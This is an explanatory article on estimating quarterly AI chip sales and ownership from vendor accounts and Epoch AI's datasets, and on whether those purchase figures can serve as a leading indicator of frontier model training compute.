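# Quarterly AI chip purchases as a leading indicator of frontier training compute

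## What chip purchase figures measure and what they are used to predict

Quarterly AI chip purchase figures are estimates of how many AI chips each large technology company acquired in a quarter, broken down by chip type. Outside analysts have to estimate the counts because vendors do not consistently disclose how many chips they sell, and buyers report their total capital spending without saying how much of it went to chips. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, compiles the main public set. Forecasters care about the counts because developers train AI models on these chips, and a company that has just received several hundred thousand of them may soon train a larger model than it has before. It is still unclear how well the counts predict the size of the next training runs, and how far in advance.

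### Why the chips come before the model

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a data-centre processor built for AI work. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium series as examples. The leading chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and buyers are paying mostly for the capacity to do arithmetic. FLOP counts the arithmetic operations a chip performs, and FLOP/s is how many it performs per second.

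Training compute is the total FLOP that a developer uses to train one model. To a first approximation it is a product of four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

Utilisation here means the fraction of the peak rate that the run achieves, which in practice is well below one.

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, peaks at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so a single H100 working flat out would need some 16,000 years for a run of that size. A hundred thousand of them would need 58 days at their peak rate, or about six months if they achieved a third of it. (The chip number and the utilisation are for illustration; they are not xAI's.)

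A developer has to start assembling a fleet like that well before the training run begins. The vendor ships the chips, often to a server manufacturer first, and the finished servers then have to be installed in a building with enough power and connected into a cluster. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public database of who holds the world's AI chips, going from delivery to a running cluster can take weeks or months. The developer then trains the model and usually tests it before release. The order is the same when a developer rents chips, because the cloud company had to buy them first.

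Training compute depends on both the capacity of a developer's chips and how long they run. A developer can therefore increase it by running the same chips for longer, and more chips do not always mean a larger run. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to larger numbers of chips, 27% to better chips and 33% to longer training. Purchase figures can capture the growth in the number and quality of chips, roughly two thirds of the total by that accounting, but they contain no information about how long developers intend to train.

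### Counting unlike chips in one unit

A count of chips means little when one model performs many times the operations of another. Epoch AI therefore converts everything into H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides a chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by the same figure for the H100, and multiplies that ratio by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so:

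1,000,000 TPUv7 × 2.3 = 2,300,000 H100e

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database of vendors' sales, uses each chip's peak 8-bit rate, or its 16-bit rate if the chip does not support 8-bit numbers. Epoch prefers 8-bit because developers now use such formats widely for inference (running a finished model for its users) and, as Epoch understands it, for training at the major laboratories. The choice makes little difference when comparing most pairs of chips, since halving the number of bits usually doubles the peak rate.

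The conversion makes a considerable difference. The table shows rounded median sales estimates for five chips in the third quarter of 2025, taken from the January 2026 edition of Epoch AI's estimates.

| Chip | Chips sold | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 541,000 | 2.53 | 1,367,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 347,000 | 2.53 | 877,000 |
| Google TPU v6e | 729,000 | 0.93 | 677,000 |
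| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 127,000 | 1.00 | 127,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | 51,000 | 2.33 | 119,000 |

By count, the TPU v6e comes first. By computing power it supplied half as much as the B300.

H100e is based on a chip's specifications on paper. The H200 counts as exactly one H100e because it has the same peak rate as the H100, even though it has more memory and bandwidth. How much this distorts comparisons depends on the workload. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Jason Li estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. Li's index also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Peak rate is probably the better guide for forecasting training runs, since training compute is a count of operations, but it will still overstate the capacity of a fleet whose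 chips fall short of their specifications in practice.

### Stock and flow, owner and user

The chips a company acquires in one quarter are a flow. Its installed stock is every chip it has acquired and not retired, and its operational stock is the part of that already running in a data centre. A training run uses chips from the operational stock, so quarterly purchases affect training compute only by adding to that stock.

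In an October 2026 Epoch AI analysis, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI estimates that it grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. An earlier Epoch fit over the whole period from 2022 gave 3.3-fold a year, so forecasters who still use that number are including the 2023 surge in their average. If purchases keep growing by a constant factor, the total stock of chips grows by the same factor and consists mostly of recent chips. At 2.5-fold a year, the last twelve months of purchases make up 60% of the stock and the last two years make up 84%. Because older chips are such a small share, Epoch can ignore retirements in its totals without much error.

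Quarterly purchases and the stock of chips grow at different rates when growth in purchases changes. If purchases have been growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock equals about 1.1 years of purchases at the current rate. If purchases then held level, the stock would still nearly double over the following year, to 2.1 years' worth. A slowdown is visible immediately in quarterly purchases but only gradually in the stock, which is the main argument for watching purchases even when the totals are available.

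Buyers worldwide had acquired around 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's May 2026 essay *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. This agrees with Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which says Google's 5 million H100e are roughly a quarter of the world's supply. If the stock grew 2.5-fold a year from there, it would be about 40 million by the end of September 2026. This is an extrapolation, not an Epoch count, but vendors' figures make it believable. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026, compared with the almost 4 million H100e of TPUs that Google had accumulated in total by the end of 2025.

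Most of these chips belong to companies that do not train the best-known models on them. AI developers often rent the chips they use. Epoch estimates that more than 70% of the world's AI compute belongs to five American hyperscalers, the largest buyers of computing equipment: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Smaller firms whose main business is renting out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, are called neoclouds. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. When one of them trains on a cloud company's chips, Epoch counts those chips as the cloud company's. Ownership and use can also differ within a single company. Google's 5 million H100e also serve its search engine, advertising and cloud customers, and its lab Google DeepMind used perhaps 1.6 million of them.

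### The public data

For an earlier estimate, in 2024, Epoch AI started with Nvidia's data-centre revenue from the beginning of 2022 to mid-2024, about $111 billion. It judged that 80 to 85% of this came from AI chips and divided that portion by an average chip price. For simplicity, it treated every chip from 2022 as an A100, the H100's predecessor, and every later chip as an H100. The result was roughly 3 million H100e. Epoch then split this total among the large buyers according to their share of Nvidia's revenue and added a separate estimate for Google's TPUs.

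The 2024 estimate was crude, but it has held up. Adding the Nvidia rows of the January 2026 sales data up to the end of July 2024 gives about 2.9 million H100e. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both estimates start from the same Nvidia accounts and similar prices, so a mistake about prices would affect both. The 2024 work gave only one total for two and a half years, without breaking it down by quarter or chip type, and it left out Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

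Three datasets have since filled most of that gap. Epoch AI published the sales data on 8 January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The latest update is dated 24 November 2026 in *AI chips*, Epoch AI's index of its hardware work. The data cover Nvidia's chips from 2022, Google's from 2023, and those of Amazon, AMD and Huawei from 2024. They omit the custom chips of Meta and Microsoft, which are far fewer. Each row gives a median estimate for one chip type in one calendar quarter and, for most vendors, a 90% interval (5th to 95th percentile). The intervals typically span a factor of about two. For the TPU v7 in the third quarter of 2025, the median was 51,254 chips and the interval ran from 23,949 to 78,369. The median's precision is an artefact of the model, and Epoch warns readers not to take it literally.

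The calendar-quarter figures are also partly estimates, because Nvidia and Broadcom report by fiscal quarters that end on other dates, and Epoch spreads each fiscal quarter's sales evenly over its months. If sales surged late in a fiscal quarter, some of that surge appears too early in the table.

The owners data followed on 6 April 2026 and go back to the first quarter of 2022. Epoch AI takes the sales estimates and assigns the chips to buyers, using vendors' disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It publishes the result in three views. Two show cumulative totals, and the third, "quarterly acquisitions by chip type", shows the flow that matters to a forecaster. Each row in that view estimates how many chips of one type an owner acquired in one quarter, such as the number of B300s Microsoft acquired in the third quarter of 2025. Epoch assigned every 2025 TPU to Google, so Google's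 TPU acquisitions in a quarter should equal the TPU sales figure for that quarter. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch has to estimate each buyer's share, which adds a second source of error.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users*, released in September 2026, estimates how much compute OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX) had available, regardless of who owned the chips. Of the three datasets, it is the most closely related to training runs but the least frequent, with only year-end values. Forecasters who want quarterly changes have to take them from the owners data and infer what they mean for the developers.

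All three are working estimates, and some revisions have been large. According to its record of changes, Epoch AI raised its estimate of the computing power of all TPUs by 36% in January 2026 after changing its assumptions about Google's product mix. Two months later, it cut its count of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, based on figures disclosed by Amazon.

### What would make purchases a leading indicator

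A leading indicator is a series that turns before the thing it is meant to predict. Chip purchases qualify only if they move before training compute does, the figures are public before the model appears, and a forecast that uses them is more accurate than one that extends the past trend.

Chips are bought before they are used for training, but this does not guarantee that a change in purchases will precede a change in training compute. A developer can enlarge its next training run without buying more chips, by reassigning chips from inference or experiments or by training for longer. It can also buy many chips and use them to serve customers. Purchases are a reliable leading indicator only if the share of chips used for the largest run stays fairly steady or changes predictably.

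The figures are also published late. Epoch's growth estimate of late October 2026 relied on Nvidia accounts for a quarter that had ended in July, so its newest sales data were already three months old. Epoch did not publish its quarterly estimates for 2022 to 2025 until 2026. A forecaster in 2023 had Nvidia's revenue but not these estimates, so if a historical test finds a good fit between the revised estimates and old models, that would not prove that anyone could have made the forecast at the time.

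The comparison with the trend is, I think it is fair to say, where most of the practical value lies.

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. At that rate, training compute would grow 25-fold in two years, while a stock of chips growing 2.5-fold a year would grow only about sixfold. The two forecasts differ by a factor of four, and both can come true only if developers put a growing share of their chips into the largest run, train for longer or raise utilisation. Purchase figures are useful if they help show which forecast is more likely to be right.

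Estimating the size of a training run from a vendor's accounts takes five steps. Most of them multiply the previous result by an uncertain factor, so a factor that is double its true value doubles the final estimate unless another error offsets it.

1. **From revenue to chip counts.** Analysts combine a vendor's reported revenue with estimated prices to find how many chips of each type it sold.
2. **From chip counts to owners.** They divide those chips among the companies that bought them.
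3. **From delivery to a working cluster.** They allow for the time that owners need to install the chips and switch them on.
4. **From owners to developers.** They estimate how much of each owner's capacity a given developer uses, whether as a tenant or as a division of the same company.
5. **From a developer's chips to one training run.** They judge what part of that capacity goes into a single final training run, the one that produces a released model, and then apply a utilisation and a duration to get FLOP.

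## Estimating how many chips of each type were sold in a quarter

How analysts count the chips of each type depends on what the vendor publishes. Nvidia publishes a good deal, while Amazon offers little more than a few remarks to investors.

For most vendors, the number of chips sold is estimated by dividing revenue by price, as in Epoch AI's 2024 estimate, but now separately for each chip type. This is difficult because vendors rarely disclose how much revenue each chip type brought in, and almost never disclose what customers paid for it.

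### Nvidia: revenue divided by price

Nvidia reports the revenue of its data-centre division every quarter and splits it into compute and networking. Networking covers the cables and switches that connect chips to each other, so Epoch AI sets it aside and starts from compute, which has made up 82% to 89% of the division's revenue since early 2023. Compute revenue still includes some software and rented cloud capacity, worth about $2 billion in 2024. Epoch assumes that hardware accounts for 95 to 99% of it. For each chip type, then:

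chips sold = compute revenue × hardware share × the chip's share of revenue ÷ its average price

Nvidia's fiscal 2025, which ran from February 2024 to January 2025, is a convenient example because the company was selling three different kinds of chip. Most of its revenue came from the H100 and H200, the main chips of its Hopper generation. It also sold the H20, a much slower Hopper chip designed for China to comply with American export rules. It began selling Blackwell, the next generation, in the last quarter.

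Compute revenue for the year was $102.3 billion. Subtracting 3% for software and cloud leaves $99.2 billion. About 13% of that came from the H20 and $11 billion from Blackwell, and the rest is attributed to the H100 and H200.

| Chip | Revenue | Average price | Chips sold | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | $12.9 billion | $12,200 | 1.1 million | 0.15 | 0.16 million |
| Blackwell | $11.0 billion | $37,000 | 0.3 million | 2.53 | 0.75 million |
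| H100 and H200 | $75.3 billion | $28,200 | 2.7 million | 1.00 | 2.67 million |

This simplifies Epoch's model, which treats each fiscal quarter separately and uses ranges where the table has single numbers. The model repeatedly draws a value from each range and reports the median and 90% interval of the results. The simplified estimates are still close to those in the January 2026 edition of Epoch AI's sales table, where the rows for calendar 2024 add up to 2.67 million H100s and H200s, 0.96 million H20s and 0.20 million Blackwells. Epoch's Blackwell figure is lower than the simplified estimate because calendar 2024 leaves out January 2025, when Nvidia was already shipping Blackwells in volume.

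Total revenue is the most reliable input. The share from each type of chip comes mostly from what Nvidia's executives tell investors. For example, they said Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025 and made up nearly 70% of data-centre compute revenue in the next quarter. Where they gave no breakdown, Epoch AI either makes a judgement or groups chips together. It counts the H200 with the H100 and the weaker B100 with the B200, and assumes sales of the L40, a lower-grade data-centre chip, were zero.

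Prices are the weakest input. Epoch collects them from press reports and analysts' notes, and arrives at these ranges for the H100 and H200:

- $27,000 to $35,000 in 2023, when there was reportedly a widespread shortage
- $25,000 to $32,000 in 2024
- $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025

Putting the two ends of the 2024 range into the example above gives anywhere from 2.4 to 3.0 million chips.

The price per chip is also ambiguous because Nvidia sells part of its output as complete servers. By one estimate, an eight-chip H100 server costs about 38% more than the eight chips inside it, so dividing revenue from these servers by the price of a bare chip would give far too many chips. But a 2023 estimate put Nvidia's own servers at only 20% of its data-centre revenue, with companies such as Dell and Supermicro assembling most of the rest, so the other server parts would make up less than a tenth of that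 revenue. Epoch doesn't model this separately and sets its price ranges wide enough to allow for it.

The server problem is worse with Blackwell because Nvidia's customers mostly install these chips in racks of 72. HSBC, a bank, put the price of a rack with B200-class chips at $2.6 million, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated $3.2 to $3.5 million. That is $36,000 to $49,000 per chip, but some of the money pays for networking equipment, which Nvidia books separately, and some goes to other companies that supply parts. Epoch uses $33,000 to $42,000 and calls the width of its range "somewhat unprincipled". For the B300, an upgraded Blackwell chip, it adds 10 to 20%, which gives $38,000 to $49,000.

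A new chip has little price history. In August 2026, Nvidia told investors that its new Vera Rubin systems would bring in about 20% of data-centre revenue in the quarter to October, or about $20 billion. Estimates of the price per rack ranged from $5 million to $7.8 million. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* therefore estimated sales of 183,500 to 286,100 Rubin chips, assuming Nvidia sold them only in full racks.

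A forecaster can use the same arithmetic to make a first estimate on the day Nvidia reports its results. In the quarter to July 2026, its data-centre revenue was $89 billion, according to The Irish Times' *Nvidia forecasts 70% sales growth fuelled by relentless AI boom* (2026). If compute made up 84.5% of that, as it did in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, and hardware made up 97% of compute, chip revenue was about $73 billion. At $43,000 per chip, the middle of the B300 price range, that is 1.7 million chips, or 4.3 million H100e. The full price range gives 1.5 to 1.9 million chips.

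Assuming every chip sold in the quarter was a B300 is crude, though less so than it would have been a year earlier. Epoch AI noted that Nvidia had booked no Rubin sales by July, and a forecast in I-Connect007's *Rubin Faces Delays; Blackwell to Drive 70%+ of NVIDIA High-End GPU Shipments* put Hopper at only 7% of Nvidia's high-end shipments in 2026. The price assumption is a larger risk because the price range dates from 2025.

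### Google and AMD: estimating the revenue first

Google does not sell most of its TPUs, so it has no chip revenue to report. It buys them from Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips and arranges their manufacture, so Epoch AI estimates Google's purchases from Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom reports its AI semiconductor revenue and has told investors that custom chips make up 65 to 70% of it, or $8 to $8.5 billion in fiscal 2024. Meta, the other large customer, spent about $987 million, which it had to disclose because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board. That left $7 to $7.5 billion for Google. For 2025, Epoch starts from $13 billion of custom-chip revenue and attributes about $12 billion to Google, partly because analysts put Google's share near 90%.

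No list of TPU prices exists either, so Epoch builds them up from the cost of production. It adds up the processor itself, its high-bandwidth memory, the packaging that joins the two, and smaller parts such as the circuit board. Then it adds Broadcom's profit:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

The TPU v6e costs roughly $1,750 to make. Epoch puts Broadcom's margin between 50 and 65%, and at the midpoint of that range Google pays about $4,100 per chip. The v7 costs about $5,000 to make, so at the same margin Google pays about $12,000. Broadcom doesn't disclose the exact margin, which makes the chip count uncertain. Google would pay $3,500 for a v6e at a 50% margin and $5,000 at 65%, so the same total spending would buy over 40% more chips at the lower margin.

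The last input is which TPUs Google bought in each quarter. Google doesn't disclose this, so Epoch relies on conversations with experts and the dates Google announced each model. These sources suggest that production switches quickly from one generation to the next, with far less overlap than at Nvidia.

TPU sales are getting harder to estimate. In 2024 and 2025, nearly all of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue came from Google, so an error in estimating Google's share could not be very large. Broadcom is now also delivering TPUs for Anthropic and custom chips for OpenAI and Meta, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. It has also started production shipments of another TPU, the v8i, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, and outsiders have to guess that chip's price.

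A rough calculation shows how much the estimate of TPU shipments depends on TPUs' share of Broadcom's custom chips. Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue reached $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. Suppose custom chips were still 65% of that revenue and every TPU was a v7 at $12,000. If TPUs made up 90% of the custom chips, as they roughly did in 2025, Broadcom shipped about 810,000 of them. If they made up 78%, which is HSBC's forecast for Google's share in 2026, it shipped about 710,000. Epoch AI estimates roughly 800,000.

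AMD reports revenue from its Instinct AI chips together with revenue from its server processors. Epoch AI separates the two using AMD's statements that Instinct brought in more than $5 billion in 2024 and that quarterly MI300 revenue first passed $1 billion in the second quarter of that year. It estimates the split for the other quarters. For the third quarter of 2025, it puts Instinct's share at 40 to 53% of the combined $4.34 billion, so the high revenue estimate is about a third above the low one. Prices are also uncertain, at $10,000 to $15,000 for the MI300X.

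These errors matter less because AMD's sales are small. In the January 2026 table, AMD's sales for that quarter are about 200,000 H100e, compared with 2.4 million for Nvidia.

### Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon: counts without a revenue model

Amazon designs its Trainium chips for its own data centres and publishes no quarterly revenue figures from which to estimate their number. On 5 February 2026 it announced that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", and Epoch AI now uses that number as its estimate for the end of 2025. The estimate is uncertain because "landed" might mean delivered or already running, Amazon said "over" 1.4 million on its earnings call, and the announcement came five weeks after the end of the year. Epoch thinks these uncertainties might add about 10% error.

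*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) gives the reasoning behind the earlier estimate of 2.5 million. It uses satellite images and Amazon's own statements to estimate that two campuses Amazon built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, held 1.3 million Trainium2 chips by early January 2026. It then estimates that the two sites held about half of all Trainium2 chips in existence, with 2 to 3 million as a plausible range for the total.

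Both steps were inaccurate. Epoch AI later estimated that the two campuses had about 1.03 million chips at the end of December, which is 74% of Amazon's total of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips rather than the assumed half. Both errors raised the estimate, and together they nearly doubled it. The true figure was well below the stated range, even though Epoch AI had noted in the January table that it was "relatively confident" of a total above 2 million.

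Better evidence was available at the time. Early in 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast that 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips would be made that year, based on the packaging capacity reserved at TSMC, which manufactures them. You et al. cited this forecast but thought it was too low. Epoch's estimate for 2025, which takes Amazon's later statements into account, is 1.1 million.

The correction removed about 740,000 H100e, at 0.67 H100e per chip, or roughly 5% of the 15 million that the January edition counted worldwide. It matters much more for forecasts of Anthropic's next model than for the world total, because Anthropic is the main user of these chips.

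Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei and instead weighs other analysts' counts. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of the older Ascend 910B and 653,000 of the newer 910C. The brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. The U.S. Commerce Department gave 200,000 for all Ascend chips, perhaps because it counted only those made entirely within China. Epoch settled on 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs, mostly because SemiAnalysis had published by far the most detail.

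Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, is one of the few companies to publish a unit count in its annual report. It sold 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. Epoch estimates that 7,204 of them were cheap chips for small devices, by dividing that segment's revenue by a price of about 471 yuan per chip. That leaves 110,232 of the Siyuan 590, Cambricon's data-centre chip. At 0.26 H100e each, they total less than 30,000 H100e.

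### Fitting fiscal quarters to the calendar

Nvidia's fiscal quarters end in late January, April, July and October, and Broadcom's end about a week later. Epoch AI spreads each fiscal quarter's sales evenly over that quarter, so its estimate for a calendar quarter takes roughly the first month from one fiscal quarter's accounts and the last two months from the next.

This works well when sales change slowly. But suppose a vendor sold 100,000 chips a month through September and 200,000 a month from October. Its accounts for the fiscal quarter from August to October would show 400,000 chips, which the method would spread evenly at about 133,000 a month.

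| | July–September | October–December | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual sales | 300,000 | 600,000 | 2.0-fold |
| After interpolation | 367,000 | 533,000 | 1.45-fold |

Sales doubled from one quarter to the next, but the interpolated figures show less than half of that growth. They also show a 22% increase in the summer that never happened. A forecaster watching for purchases to speed up would see the change a quarter too early and underestimate it. A drop in sales would likewise appear too early and too small. Anyone who mainly wants to detect turning points is probably better off using the fiscal-quarter results, which Epoch's models also produce, despite their awkward dates.

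Some rows contain even less quarterly information. In the January 2026 table, Huawei sold 100,000 910Bs in every quarter of 2024 and 150,000 910Cs in every quarter of 2025. These are annual estimates divided by four, so all of Huawei's growth appears between the fourth quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. The table also has Amazon receiving 125,000 Trainium2 chips in the first quarter of 2024, although the chip only launched late that year. For its newer Trainium estimates, Epoch AI suggests a steady growth rate of 11 to 22% a quarter through 2025, which is more plausible but still based on very few data points.

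The last quarter in any edition needs care because its data may be incomplete. The January table ends with accounts that ran to 26 October 2025, so its row for the fourth quarter contains less than four weeks of Nvidia sales. Epoch marks these rows as incomplete, but anyone who plotted them anyway would see Nvidia fall from 2.4 million H100e to 0.7 million. Once the later accounts were in, Epoch's figure for the quarter was 2,957,362 H100e (quoted in Duprey, 2026, *The 1 Number That Shows Why Nvidia Is Not Done Growing*), up 25% from the previous quarter.

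### Checking the estimates against Nvidia's own totals

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold a total of 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million Blackwells through October, excluding China. Huang was counting the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell package separately, so by the usual count Nvidia had sold 3 million Blackwells. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells for the same period.

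The model's estimate is therefore 8% too high for Hopper and 15% too low for Blackwell. The two errors partly cancel in terms of computing power, so the total is about 7% too low. That is good for an estimate that outsiders made from financial accounts and press reports.

In January 2026, however, Epoch AI found a bug that had made its code use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than it intended. Fixing the bug raised the Hopper count above what Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch raised its price assumptions, and the total ended up almost where it had been. That was a sensible use of the disclosure, but it means the disclosure can't also be used to test the adjusted model.

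Huang also said that the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch's allocation gives Hopper about $126 billion. At $25,000 a chip, that would mean 5 million chips, too many to round to 4 million. At $30,000 it would mean 4.2 million, but that price is well above Huang's average. Rounding might explain some of the difference, and so might the server parts and L40s that Epoch counts as Hopper revenue. Epoch says it has not resolved the discrepancy.

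The Blackwell comparison is more informative and suggests that the published intervals are too narrow. In the January table, the 90% interval for a quarter of B300 sales extends only about 17% either way. Adding the top ends of the intervals for every Blackwell row gives 2.97 million chips, just short of Huang's 3 million, even though that sum assumes the model erred in the same direction every quarter. Huang's figure is rounded, so the true number could be a little lower, though Epoch points out that the head of a listed company is more likely to round down. It would be sensible for a forecaster to widen Nvidia's intervals somewhat, at least for a generation that has recently come on sale.

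### Why the mix matters more than the count

The same mistake can affect the estimated number of chips very differently from their estimated computing power. The table below shows each chip's H100e divided by its price, using the prices above and Epoch's median prices for the B300 and the TPUs.

| Chip | Price | H100e per chip | H100e per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | $12,200 | 0.15 | 12 |
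| Nvidia H100 and H200 | $28,200 | 1.00 | 35 |
| Nvidia B200 | $37,000 | 2.53 | 68 |
| Nvidia B300 | $43,000 | 2.53 | 59 |
| TPU v5e | $2,700 | 0.20 | 74 |
| TPU v6e | $4,100 | 0.93 | 226 |
| TPU v7 | $12,000 | 2.33 | 194 |

(The figures are useful for comparing chips from one vendor. They say little about whether Google gets a better deal than Nvidia's customers do, because the TPU prices leave out what Google spends on designing the chips.)

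If $5 billion of the revenue assigned to Hopper in the fiscal 2025 example really came from Blackwell, the estimated number of chips would fall by 1%, because Blackwells cost more, but the estimated computing power would rise by almost 5%. The effect on computing power is stronger for TPUs, because a dollar spent on the v6e buys three times as much of it as a dollar spent on the v5e.

In January 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate of the total computing power of Google's TPUs by 36%, although its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by only about 5% and of their total cost by 3%. After talking to experts, Epoch had concluded that Google moves to new generations faster than it had assumed, so it attributed more of each quarter's spending to newer chips and less to older ones. It also lowered its estimate of Broadcom's margin.

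The TPU figures for 2026 show real growth of the same kind. According to Epoch AI, the number of TPUs Broadcom shipped rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters, while their total computing power doubled, because the average chip became more powerful. The disagreement about Huawei is also mainly about the mix of chips. Bernstein's total for 2025 is 13% lower than SemiAnalysis's, but about 30% lower in H100e because it includes far fewer of the newer chips.

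The mix of chip types can matter even more for work other than training. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips supplied about half of the world's peak computing power but 73% of its estimated capacity for agentic inference, according to Epoch figures reported by the technology site iXBT in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

The mix of chip types is the input with the least evidence behind it. Vendors have to report revenue and journalists find out prices, but the split between TPU generations is based largely on what a few experts told Epoch. The mix is most uncertain when one generation is replacing another, which is also when computing power per dollar is changing fastest.

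### Chips outside the count

Epoch AI believes that the AI chips it leaves out add up to less than 10% of the world's computing power, though it describes its research on most of them as limited. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its own MTIA chips, but most are probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's power. Microsoft has installed some of its Maia chips and says little about them. Intel once aimed to sell 200,000 to 250,000 of its Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 on paper, but probably fell far short. Epoch also leaves out chips from the startups Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova, as well as Amazon's Trainium3. Trainium3 became generally available in December 2025, and Epoch had not yet modelled it when it last described its method.

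The 10% figure is based on the 2025 market, and the missing group may be growing. Broadcom is now shipping OpenAI's chip. Nvidia has absorbed much of Groq, and the forecast reported by I-Connect007 puts demand for Nvidia's new inference chips, called LPUs, at several hundred thousand units in 2026. Most of these chips are for inference, so leaving them out shouldn't make a forecast of training runs much less accurate, though it could have an indirect effect if they free other chips for training.

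The count is least complete for China. Epoch excludes gaming and workstation chips everywhere, which is reasonable in countries where companies can buy better ones. But Chinese companies bought more than a million such chips from Nvidia in one year for simpler AI tasks, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs*. The same report includes a forecast that China will make 3.5 million AI chips of its own in 2026, twice as many as the year before. That implies about 1.75 million in 2025, whereas Epoch's estimates for Huawei and Cambricon add up to 0.9 million. Some of the missing chips may be simple ones that add little computing power, and some probably come from makers that Epoch doesn't track.

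ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count every chip that China had bought, smuggled or made, or could use remotely, and arrived at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents. A separate estimate, based on the compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, was nearly the same. ChinaTalk was still confident in its estimate only to within a factor of ten.

A revenue model also leaves out chips the vendor has made but not yet sold. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory at the end of January 2026, including $8.8 billion of finished products, according to Epoch AI's work on chip components. Reuters reported that the company had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably meant for Chinese customers once the American government allowed the sales. It is right to leave out unsold chips, because they can't be used to train models while they sit in a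 warehouse. But 700,000 H100e is about a quarter of what Nvidia sold in the last quarter of 2025, so if Nvidia sold all of them at once, its sales for that quarter would jump without any increase in production.

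## Assigning the chips to owners

The sales estimates give the number of chips Nvidia sold in a quarter but not who received them. Nvidia sells to many companies, often through server makers, and doesn't name these companies in its accounts. Since Nvidia's chips supply most of the world's AI compute, most of the uncertainty about ownership comes from dividing its sales among owners.

Epoch AI starts with the share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that comes from the largest buyers as a group, splits it among those companies using analysts' estimates, and checks the result against what each company spent. For a few owners, it instead estimates the number of chips from the capacity of their data centres.

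### Nvidia's statements about its customers

Nvidia's filings give the revenue shares of its largest customers without naming them. Fortune (2025) reported that "Customer A" and "Customer B" accounted for 23% and 16% of revenue in the quarter to July 2025. In the quarter to October 2026, the three largest accounted for 14%, 11% and 11%, according to Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026). But these are the companies that pay Nvidia directly, and many of them assemble servers for others. About 20% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026 came from companies headquartered in Taiwan, yet Nvidia attributed 76% of its data-centre revenue from those companies to end customers in the United States and Europe.

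Nvidia's statements to investors are more useful for working out who owns the chips. Its executives regularly report the share of data-centre revenue that comes from large customers, and Epoch AI assumes this share includes hardware bought through intermediaries.

| Quarter ending | Group | Share of data-centre revenue | Probable members |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Cloud service providers | Roughly 45% | Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle |
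| January 2025 | Large cloud service providers | About 50% | The same four |
| April 2025 | Large cloud service providers | Just under 50% | The same four |
| July 2025 | Large cloud service providers | About 50% | The same four |
| January 2026 | Hyperscalers | Slightly over 50% | The same four and Meta |

The share barely changes after 2024, but the group it covers expands from four cloud companies to five hyperscalers by adding Meta. Meta accounts for more than a tenth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, so if the four cloud companies made up 50%, the five hyperscalers made up about 60%. The last row therefore shows a decline, which is easy to miss in press coverage. Fortune (2026), for example, reported the January 2026 figure as the share of "large cloud service providers", although Nvidia's finance chief was referring to all five companies.

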